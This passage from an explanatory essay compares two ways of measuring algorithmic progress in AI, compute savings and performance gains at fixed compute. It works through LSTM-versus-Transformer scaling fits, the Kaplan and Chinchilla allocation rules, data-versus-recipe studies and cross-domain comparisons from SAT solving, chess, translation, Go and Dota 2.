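If k rises over time, both measures depend on the budget. For example, the compute needed for a fixed score might fall faster each year at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and the gain at fixed compute would also grow with the budget. Ho and colleagues, who give this example, note that it matters for the debate over whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute. Testing whether the rate depends on scale would take a series of frontier models at widely separated budgets, and they had too few to try. They present their results assuming that the rate is the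 same at every scale.

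## Methods whose advantage grows with compute

If a new method has a steeper scaling curve than the old one, its compute savings grow with the budget, so no single number describes them. At a small enough budget, the new method may be worse.

The old method in the first invented example scores 40 at 10^21 FLOP and gains three points with each doubling of compute. Suppose a rival scores only 38 at that budget but gains five points per doubling. Both methods score 43 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 4 × 10^21 the rival leads by two points, and the old method needs about 1.6 times the compute to match it. At 16 × 10^21 the lead is six points, and the old method needs four times the compute. A researcher who compared them only at 10^21 FLOP would choose the old method, although the rival is better at every budget above 2 × 10^21.

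Loss curves behave in the same way when their scaling exponents differ. If each method's reducible loss is A × C^(−a), the savings at the old method's score are proportional to

C^(1 − a_old / a_new)

and the savings at the new method's score are proportional to

C^(a_new / a_old − 1)

If the two methods have equal exponents, both powers are zero and the savings are constant. If the new method has a larger exponent, both powers are positive and the savings grow without limit.

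### LSTMs and Transformers at matched budgets

Gundlach and colleagues measured such a pair directly by training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of web text. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each type of network, they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size. They gave every network 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual amount, so that no run would stop before it reached the best loss for its compute.

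They then fixed the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs from 10^16 FLOP upward. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

The fitted coefficients (86.2 for the Transformer, 39.7 for the LSTM) let us compute both measures at any budget.

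| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's reducible loss | Transformer's reducible loss | Performance gain | Savings at the LSTM's score | Savings at the Transformer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 6.23 | 6.60 | −0.37 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^17 | 2.88 | 2.26 | 0.62 | 14 | 37 |
| 10^19 | 2.12 | 1.47 | 0.64 | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 360 | 3,600 |

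Only the rows for 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP fall within the range of the experiments, where the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP. The savings are also approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. At the two thresholds above, the rounded fits give 6.8 and 25 instead of 7.9 and 29.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 10^17 FLOP can be correctly reported in three ways. The Transformer's loss is 0.62 lower, it can reach the LSTM's loss with 14 times less compute, and the LSTM needs 37 times more compute to reach the Transformer's loss.

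The compute savings keep growing down the table, but the performance gain peaks at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and then shrinks, because both methods have less reducible loss left to remove.

The fitted curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM performs better. The crossing point is a thousand times below the start of the fitted range, so it is weak evidence about where the real curves cross, but other work suggests that they do cross. In a 2021 study of speech models, Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers at small sizes, but that the Transformers had a steeper curve. Karpathy's miniature Vision Transformer, which performed worse than the 1989 digit reader, may be a similar case.

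### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. They estimate that 2023 methods were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better division of compute between network size and text for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The paper's abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives the total from an earlier version, 6,930. Ho and colleagues' model implies a 22,000-fold improvement, 6.5 times the revised total.

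The published total of 3,360 appears to measure savings at the new method's score, which gives a larger figure than measuring at the old method's score. The Transformer and the better division of compute together account for a factor of 1,309 in that total. This is close to the result from the published fits for an older Transformer recipe, in which an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the compute to match the Transformer's score at the 2023 budget. But the paper formally defines savings at the old method's score, where the same fits give a factor of only about 230. With that factor, the total would be around 600.

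The gap between the two exponents matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues changed it by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and kept the coefficient A fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is much harsher than the data justify. A is the reducible loss at one FLOP, 16 orders of magnitude below the experiments, so changing the exponent with A fixed moves the curve away from the losses they measured.

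The performance gain is much less sensitive to the same uncertainty. If we hold the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and vary only the LSTM's exponent, the Transformer's lead at the 2023 budget ranges from 0.44 to 0.68. The highest value is about one and a half times the lowest, whereas for the total savings it is 74 times the lowest.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the extrapolation heroic because it covers about five orders of magnitude, and points out that the scale dependence might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues worry that a more thorough search for good settings might produce a steeper LSTM curve, since the field took years to find good settings for large Transformers and they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tested whether a second layer would help, but the two-layer LSTM did worse than their single-layer version at every size and had a smaller exponent.

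*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check at intermediate budgets, using results from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. On English-to-German translation, the basic Transformer scored higher than an ensemble of older models while using 23 times less compute (3.3 × 10^18 FLOP versus 7.7 × 10^19). On English-to-French, a larger Transformer roughly matched a similar ensemble that had used 52 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a factor of 77 at 2017 budgets. These factors come from different tasks and scores, but they are close enough to make a large advantage at that scale believable.

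### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Changing how compute is divided between network size and training text can also produce savings that depend on scale, even when the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger network. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a network 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that network size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

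Gundlach and colleagues estimate the cost of the older rule with the loss formula from the Chinchilla study:

L − 1.69 = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the second is the loss from having too few training tokens (D). Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one term only by increasing the other. The table shows the result of applying each rule with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

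| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from network size | Loss from limited text | Total reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

The Kaplan rule trains a very large network on too little data. The Chinchilla rule can reach the same loss, 0.53, with 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 3.7-fold saving in compute.

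The saving first shrinks and then grows as the compute budget increases. By the same formula, it is 2.6-fold at 10^16 FLOP, where the Kaplan rule makes networks too small, and almost nothing at 10^19, where the two rules nearly agree. It then rises to 1.9-fold at 10^21 and about 18-fold at 10^24. Beyond 10^24, each tenfold increase in compute roughly triples the saving.

The error was therefore hard to see at the scale of the original experiments, but it wasted a lot of compute at the scale where developers later applied the rule. Later studies traced it to the use of small networks, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a warm-up period of the same length for every run. The formula makes the size of the historical saving look more certain than it is, because nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

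### The reference method determines the rate

When savings depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which old method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of Transformers that differ only in training compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year. Each is a mixture-of-experts model, a network that runs only a few of its many parts for each token. The researchers assume that this design needs half the compute of an ordinary "dense" Transformer for the same performance at every scale.

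These models' compute savings over LSTMs grow by about 63% a year, while their savings over dense Transformers stay at twofold. As in Byrnes's hypothetical case, the 63% growth comes entirely from rising compute budgets, not from new inventions.

The rate at which savings grow also depends on which model's score is held fixed. With the fitted exponents for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, 4.1-fold annual growth in compute raises the savings by 48% a year at the LSTM's score and 73% a year at the Transformer's. The published rate of 63% lies between them.

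A performance gain also has to be measured against a reference model, but it doesn't produce the same illusion of steady exponential progress. A twofold compute saving over a dense Transformer removes about 6% of the reducible loss at every budget, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each year as budgets grow. The reduction in loss relative to an LSTM is almost constant between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP and then declines.

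Because some methods help more at larger scale, estimates of algorithmic progress are much lower when compute is held constant. Forethought compared two figures for 2017 to 2025 from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Compute savings were 21,400-fold along the actual path of rising budgets, doubling every seven months, but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP, doubling every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold savings came from the switch to Transformers. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put a decade of progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware if its efficiency doubled every two years.

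### Improvements that save a constant factor

Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave savings that did not depend on scale. They measured the savings by removing one modern component at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and counting the extra compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, to an earlier position cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Using AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer, cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way to encode word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

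These factors don't multiply. The product of the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 was a 3.55-fold saving, but the measured saving was 1.33-fold. Including the switch from LSTMs, the product was 21.7-fold and the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern system suit one another, so putting one old part back does more harm than that part did in the old system. The measured savings are also imprecise. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the 1.33-fold saving to 2.7-fold and the 7.9-fold saving to 5.9-fold.

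The similar exponents suggest that these savings are constant. A Transformer with the four changes reversed had an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. If that difference is real, the savings grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, or 1.6-fold over five such increases. The savings from replacing the LSTM with the modern Transformer grow about 25-fold over the same range. Training with SGD instead of AdamW also barely changed the slope, though the SGD runs were less stable and their curve bent slightly at small budgets.

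Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers. So improvements that steepen the curve may be rare, and one well-measured factor may be enough to describe most improvements.

Mixture-of-experts models are the main disputed case. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of two from the literature because they couldn't test the design properly at small scale. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* argues that it is too low, estimating from one set of comparisons at equal compute that the saving is about threefold when one part in eight runs for each token and sixfold when one part in 32 does. To get the full saving, developers must train these models on three to six times as much text per active parameter, so studies that train both designs on the same amount of text miss much of the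 difference.

Forethought points to two studies of compute savings. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the saving grows with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if the saving does grow with compute, the rate of zero against dense Transformers is too low, and a larger share of progress depends on scale than Gundlach and colleagues found.

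Byrnes doubts the total for the opposite reason. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he notes that the paper seemed to explain nearly all of Ho and colleagues' estimate although it left out the inventions that made long contexts practical. He thinks those inventions should have contributed something, so he suspects small errors elsewhere. He was writing about the earlier total, and the revised one leaves more room for other sources of progress.

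### A test at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues also tested for scale dependence by training versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added one change at a time and ran every version for 50,000 steps, so versions of the same size had roughly the same compute budget. They reported the lowest loss and the compute savings at the unmodified model's final loss.

They expected sparse attention and multi-query attention to help only at larger scale. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, parts of the network share stored information to save memory. They expected layer normalization and rotary position encoding to help at every size. The last row of the table adds FlashAttention to those two, though it contributed almost nothing here.

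| Change | Fall in loss, 50M | Savings, 50M | Fall in loss, 110M | Savings, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | −0.047 | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | −0.087 | 0.52 | 0.124 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 0.074 | 1.84 | 0.044 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 0.074 | 1.87 | 0.144 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | 0.143 | 3.48 | 0.255 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as support for their view, since changes that made the small model worse had savings of roughly one in the larger model. But the savings for these rows can't be right as described. With either change, the larger model ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, so it must have reached that version's final loss within 50,000 steps, and the savings must be at least one. For sparse attention, the fall in loss suggests a clear improvement at 110 million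 parameters, but the savings suggest a slight disadvantage.

In the last row, the performance gain nearly doubled from the small model to the large one, while the compute savings nearly halved. Sanderson and colleagues still classify these algorithmic changes as independent of compute because they helped at both sizes.

This happens because the training curves differ in steepness. The improved large model reached the unmodified version's final loss after about 28,000 steps and lowered its loss by a further 0.255 in the remaining 22,000. The improved small model reached its unmodified version's final loss after about 14,000 steps but lowered its loss by only 0.143 in the remaining 36,000. When loss is still falling quickly, a large improvement in loss corresponds to few extra training steps.

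These curves also come from networks of a fixed size that had not finished learning. The full-size version of this model needs about 600,000 steps to converge. In scaling curves, the network grows with the budget, so the savings here could differ from those in a comparison like Gundlach and colleagues'. A factor of about two in size is a short range from which to predict results at the largest budgets.

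Tom Davidson, who led the work on post-training enhancements, questions how much scale dependence limits research. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports his argument that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest ones. Henry Josephson, a co-author of the two-size experiment, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal which methods improve with scale.

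A new method's performance curve can start below the old method's and later cross it. Before the crossing, a researcher can see the new method's steeper slope only by testing several sizes, because a test at one size shows only that the new method scored lower.

### Gains from better training text

Differences in training text may also account for some of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't explain. They didn't test this, but they cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency.

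Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the contribution of data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the collections run from OpenWebText, made of pages linked from Reddit, to a heavily filtered selection of the whole web. They trained models on combinations of the two with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks.

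At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text cut the compute needed to reach the 2019 level by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The saving from recipes is of the same order as the small constant factors in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. It doesn't include the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because every recipe since 2019 already used a Transformer.

Patel and Han conclude that the two sources of progress are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, a fixed effect for the recipe plus one for the text explain 88% of the variation in scores. If the compute savings from the two sources were also independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Additive performance gains imply multiplicative compute savings only if scores rise in straight, parallel lines with the logarithm of compute,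 and these results suggest that they don't.

Some of the curves may also cross. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, a 2022 model, did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at 10^19 FLOP, though Patel and Han think noise in the benchmark may be responsible. The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales, because OpenWebText has only about nine billion tokens and training would run out of data.

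Patel and Han warn that their budgets are too small to determine what matters at the frontier. Many recipe changes keep training stable or save memory in very large runs, so a test at 10^19 FLOP captures little of their benefit. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most past progress to data but sees signs that architectures and optimizers have begun to contribute more.

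For filtered text, the bias may go in the opposite direction. A small network has limited capacity and benefits from careful selection, while a large one needs so much text that aggressive filtering means training on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study cited by Forethought, found that the advantage of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until using all the text is best. If that holds generally, the 12-fold saving from filtering would shrink at larger compute budgets, while the savings from some recipes would grow.

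## Which measure comparisons across domains have used

Comparisons of algorithmic progress across several domains mostly use compute savings. They also report results at a fixed compute budget, but usually as a rough share of progress, such as "about half came from hardware".

Four works make or collect comparisons across domains. Hernandez and Brown measured savings in translation, Go and Dota 2 as well as on ImageNet. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) presented data on fields from chess to factoring large numbers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covered the standard algorithms in computer science textbooks. Erdil and Besiroglu surveyed earlier results to put their own estimate for computer vision in context.

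The table shows what each comparison held fixed. In SAT solving, a program works out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. In mixed integer programming, a program finds the best plan for something like a delivery fleet when some quantities must be whole numbers.

| Study | Domain | What was fixed | Unit | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet, translation, Go, Dota 2 | Score | Training FLOP | 44-, 61-, 8- and 5-fold savings |
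| Sherry and Thompson | 110 families of exact algorithms | Problem and its size | Operations | Median of 6%, 15% or 28% a year, depending on size |
| Grace | SAT solving | Problems | Solving time | 5% to 15% a year |
| Grace | Mixed integer programming | Problems and machine | Solving time | Twice as fast each year |
| Grace | Chess and Go | Neither score nor budget | Elo points; stones | 50 points a year; one stone a year |
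| Grace | Factoring | Neither score nor budget | Digits | 5.5 more digits a year |
| Grace | Physics simulation | Not stated | Effective speed | About half of the gain from software |
| Grace | Machine learning | Test only, with no compute figures | Accuracy | Shrinking gains |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, survey | Vision, chess, optimization, SAT, textbook algorithms | Differs by study | Importance relative to hardware | Roughly similar |

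### Problems with a right answer

Because exact algorithms all give the right answer, Sherry and Thompson didn't have to choose a score, but they did have to choose a problem size, such as the number of items to search. For each family of algorithms that solve the same problem, they calculated

improvement = operations(old algorithm, n) / operations(new algorithm, n)

where n is the problem size. For an interval of t years, the yearly rate is the t-th root of this ratio, minus one.

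The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than computer hardware was 18% at the smallest size and 43% at the largest. Just under half of the families barely improved at any size.

In MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, a news article about the study, Thompson describes the result as how many more tasks the same computing power can do. This is a compute saving, although it sounds like a performance gain at fixed compute. The tasks are all the same size, so if each takes a thousandth of the operations, the same computer finishes a thousand times as many.

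A performance gain would be the increase in the size of problem that a fixed number of operations can solve. Sherry and Thompson considered this measure but left it out because it requires assumptions about how much computing power people have. One of their examples, finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, shows how much results would differ between the two measures. For a list of n numbers, the obvious method takes about n³ operations, and in the late 1970s Ulf Grenander found one that takes about n².

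| Operations available | Longest list, old method | Longest list, new method | Increase in list length | Compute savings at the old length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 10^18 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |

Sherry and Thompson report the millionfold saving. The increase in list length is only its square root, and both depend on scale. Choosing a problem size is as much an assumption as choosing a budget, so their reason for preferring savings isn't strong. They also had to consider budgets. Replacing an algorithm that takes 2^(2n) operations with one that takes 2^n saves a factor of 2^1,000,000,000 at a billion items, but they counted such changes as no improvement because no computer could run either algorithm.

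Grace's figures for SAT solving also measure savings on a fixed set of problems. She took 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive solving competitions between 2007 and 2011 and compared the fastest time on each. On average, the time fell to 65% of its earlier value after two years, or by 19% a year. Her summary gives 5% to 15% a year for SAT, lower than most of the rates in her tables. The organisers used the same machines in 2007 and 2009 but newer ones in 2011, so newer hardware may explain a little of the fall.

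For mixed integer programming, Grace cites a test of successive versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on 1,852 problems, apparently on a single machine. Its speed roughly doubled every year from 1991 to 2007. Hernandez and Brown extended the series to a newer solver, Gurobi, and found a doubling every 13 months over 21 years. This is a total speedup of about 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from hardware. They note that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had a reason to show fast progress. But the testers stopped each run after 30,000 seconds and recorded that time even if the solver had failed, which makes the early solvers look better than they were.

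The measured savings also depend on how researchers combine many problems into one figure. The figure for mixed integer programming comes from the total time for all problems, so the slowest problems dominate it. Grace gave every SAT problem equal weight to keep the hardest ones from almost entirely determining the result. Suppose a new solver cuts one problem from 1 second to 0.9 and another from 10,000 seconds to 1,000. The total time falls about tenfold. With equal weights, the average problem takes half as long, which is a twofold saving. This choice could explain some of the gap between the two fields.

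### Ratings, records and accuracy

Grace's other domains have no fixed set of problems. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year over three. Computers also improved over that time, so Grace looked up how many points a program gains from faster hardware and credited the rest to software. In Go, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, and fewer for stronger programs. She concluded that hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both games, though the estimates for chess were very noisy. Later chess comparisons on equal hardware don't need this subtraction.

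The record for factoring a number into primes rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. The computing time used for the records also grew, by a factor of around 10,000 after 1990. Grace says the ideal measure would be the number of digits that can be factored in a fixed time, which would show performance gains at fixed compute. The record attempts had no such limit, so she couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing.

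For machine learning, Grace collected accuracy figures but not the compute used to reach them. The best programs for working out the grammar of English sentences, for example, improved from about 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008. Grace describes such progress as "steeply diminishing" in percentage terms, but says that progress that slows on one measure always speeds up on some other. Her data end in 2013, and AI Impacts, which reproduces her findings, notes that progress in machine learning has sped up since.

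MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the announcement of Grace's report, defines algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. None of the report's six domains has a clean measurement of this. The results for SAT solving and mixed integer programming are compute savings, and the game ratings fit the definition only with an estimate of how much hardware contributed.

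### Shares of progress

Later writers often quote Grace's conclusion that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She doesn't show how she combined the domains into this range, and not all of her rates fall inside it. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, then mixed integer programming solvers, which doubled in speed every year, improved at twice the hardware rate. SAT solvers took about 10% less time each year, which is about 30% of the hardware rate measured in doublings. Chess and Go fit the range, at about 100%. The machine learning accuracies can't be included in the ratio because she had no compute figures for them.

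Erdil and Besiroglu include Grace's range in their survey and conclude that hardware and software have been about equally important across many computing problems. They also cite Koch and colleagues, who found that over about 20 years hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms sped up linear programming ninefold and mixed-integer linear programming about 50-fold. They cite another finding that hardware was about twice as important as software in chess.

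These figures are hard to compare because Koch and colleagues' are multiples of speed and the chess figure is a ratio of rating points. Speedups multiply, so a fair way to divide them into shares is to take logarithms. Algorithms then account for ln 9 / (ln 9 + ln 20), or 42%, of the progress in linear programming, and for 57% in mixed integer programming. In chess, software accounts for about 33% of the rating gain, but this is comparable with the other two percentages only if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Go ratings, at least, rise more slowly at higher levels.

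The comparison with hardware also differs between fields. Koch and colleagues compared algorithms with faster machines. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu compared algorithms with growth in training compute, which includes buying more chips as well as better ones. If developers double their spending, the share of progress from algorithms falls, even though the algorithms are the same.

The single-domain studies differ in what they held fixed. Koch and colleagues fixed the problems to solve, and Florian Dorner fixed the score in his study of reinforcement learning. Fichte and colleagues fixed the time limit for SAT solvers and counted the problems solved. Erdil and Besiroglu's survey reports only that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware for SAT. The results given as multiples come from a fixed score or fixed problems, while those from a fixed budget are given as comparisons with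 hardware.

### The savings in translation, Go and Dota 2

Hernandez and Brown used the same measure for translation and games as for ImageNet, but with published figures instead of their own training runs. For English-to-French translation, they used two earlier systems' BLEU scores as thresholds. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's post about the study gives the exact scores.

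| Older system | Score to match (BLEU) | Older system's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute up to that score (FLOP) | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, 2014 | 34.8 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 6.6 × 10^17 | 61-fold |
| GNMT, 2016 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 9-fold |

The first row uses the basic Transformer of 2017, which reached Seq2Seq's score after about 20% of its training. The second uses a larger Transformer, which reached the score of GNMT, Google's translation system, after 68% of its training.

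For Go, Hernandez and Brown compared two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo Zero and the newer AlphaZero. AlphaZero used 4.4 times less compute in total and matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the compute needed to reach that level fell by a factor of 4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000, or about eight.

The Dota 2 figure comes from OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions. OpenAI trained it for ten months, while the game's developers updated the game about every two weeks. OpenAI then trained a new version from scratch on the final version of the game, and it reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown say that some of the original compute was needed because the game kept changing, though they can't say how much. The fivefold saving therefore includes the benefit of training on an unchanging game.

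The translation data also show a performance gain that Hernandez and Brown don't report. The larger Transformer reached 39.92 BLEU with about 40% of Seq2Seq's compute, so at Seq2Seq's full budget it would lead by at least 5.1 points. Comparing Transformer with Seq2Seq therefore gives a 61-fold compute saving with one size of Transformer and a gain of at least 5.1 points with another.

### Why compute became the common unit

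There is no way to tell whether a gain of 5.1 BLEU points is more progress than a gain of 379 Elo points in chess, and averaging either with the other or with a change in error rate would be meaningless. Compute savings of 61-fold and 32-fold are both ratios of compute, so a reader can at least rank them.

Hernandez and Brown give further reasons for using compute. Most papers report a higher score without saying how much of it came from extra compute. Benchmarks also become obsolete. Programs took 15 years to reach human level on the handwritten digits of MNIST, seven years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests. When a benchmark becomes obsolete, researchers can continue a series of compute savings on a new one, but not a series of accuracies.

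Hernandez and Brown also multiply the compute saving by growth in compute to estimate how much effective compute has grown. The largest AI training runs used about 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012, and the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold over the same period, so they estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this estimate speculative. It applies the saving in image recognition to every kind of large system, including game-playing programs and language models. The estimate would be 18 million-fold with the 61-fold saving from translation and 2.4 million-fold with the eightfold saving from Go. They think 25 is probably too low, mainly because it counts only progress made after AlexNet.

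Grace had suggested a related principle seven years earlier. Someone who wants to know whether AI could speed up its own improvement should probably measure progress in units of a research input, such as compute, rather than in BLEU points.

Researchers who test optimization algorithms have made a similar argument. These algorithms search for the lowest value of a mathematical function, and each input they try takes one evaluation of the function. Nikolaus Hansen and colleagues, who develop the testing platform COCO, distinguish fixed-budget results, the lowest value an algorithm finds with a set number of evaluations, from fixed-target results, the number of evaluations it needs to reach a set value. They prefer fixed targets because "ten times faster" has the same meaning on every function, while reaching a value half as large might be trivial on one function and almost impossible on another.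 Their preference is consistent with the fact that relabelling a score changes performance gains but not compute savings.

### The same unit at different difficulties

A common unit makes compute savings easy to compare but doesn't make the thresholds equally hard. Grace's SAT data show this within a single field. She sorted the competition problems by how long the fastest solver initially took to solve them.

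| Initial solving time | Yearly fall in solving time |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

The hardest problems improved more than twice as fast as the easiest. Textbook algorithms follow the same pattern. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, Sherry and Thompson calculate a 15-fold improvement with 100 items and about a 4-million-fold improvement with 100 million. When two fields are compared, either could therefore appear to have improved faster, depending on the problem size chosen for each.

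Hansen and colleagues deal with this by setting many targets for each function, from easy to very hard, and showing how many a program reaches as its evaluations increase. Hernandez and Brown had two targets each for image recognition and translation and one each for Go and Dota 2. They used the scores of well-known systems as targets, but developers trained some of these systems more efficiently than others. Seq2Seq's score of 34.8 came from an ensemble of networks that predict together, and each network adds to the training compute. The 61-fold saving partly reflects how much compute it took to reach that score in 2014.

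On ImageNet, Hernandez and Brown's two thresholds gave nearly the same rate, but the figures for the harder one may contain an error. OpenAI's list gives a compute of 17 units for ResNet-50 and 0.75 units for EfficientNet-b1, which matched its performance. The ratio is about 23, but the list reports a 10-fold saving. If 23 were correct, the compute needed would have halved about every 12 months rather than every 17, and the two thresholds would agree less closely.

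### Four savings as yearly rates

The four headline savings cover very different lengths of time. We can convert each to a yearly rate by raising it to the power of one over the number of years. The last column gives the yearly rate over seven years, the length of the ImageNet series, assuming nobody improved the method further after the measured period.

| Task | Savings | Interval | Yearly factor | Yearly factor over seven years, with no further progress |
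|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Translation | 61-fold | 3 years | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Go | 8-fold | 1 year | 8 | 1.3 |
| Dota 2 | 5-fold | 2 months | 15,625 | 1.3 |

Dota 2 has the smallest saving and by far the highest yearly rate. The rate of 15,625 is 5 to the sixth power, which assumes that OpenAI could have repeated the fivefold saving every two months for a year. OpenAI's post puts the interval at three months, which lowers the rate to 625. Much of the saving probably came from knowledge that OpenAI gained during the ten months of the first run. If we add those months to the original two, the interval is a year and the rate is fivefold, lower than the rate for Go.

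Rounding the dates can matter almost as much. Hernandez and Brown treat the Transformer's ninefold saving over GNMT as a year of progress. Google's researchers published GNMT in September 2016 and the Transformer in June 2017, about eight and a half months later. A ninefold saving over that interval is equivalent to about 22-fold a year.

The ranking of Go and Dota 2 is not very informative because each figure comes from one company over a year or less. Hernandez and Brown also warn that these rates belong to a different regime from those for image recognition and translation. Go would have needed another 5.5-fold saving over the following six years to match ImageNet.

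The evidence that translation improved faster than image recognition is stronger. Even if we assume that translation made no progress after the Transformer, its yearly rate is slightly higher. Translation also improved faster over the same calendar years, 2014 to 2017. The compute needed to match Seq2Seq fell 61-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell about fivefold, from GoogLeNet's level to ShuffleNet's. But the translation series has only two points and ends with the Transformer, one of the largest advances in the field. An interval that ended a year earlier would have left the Transformer out.

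## Which questions each measure answers

Compute savings answer questions about who can build a system with a given score and when, while performance gains answer questions about how well a system trained with a given amount of compute will perform. Debates about competition between developers, limits on training compute and AI systems that improve themselves depend on one or the other.

### Access and performance

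In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give the two measures economic names. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach a given performance falls over time, which lets more developers reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time. On a chart of performance against investment, progress shifts the curve left (access) and up (performance).

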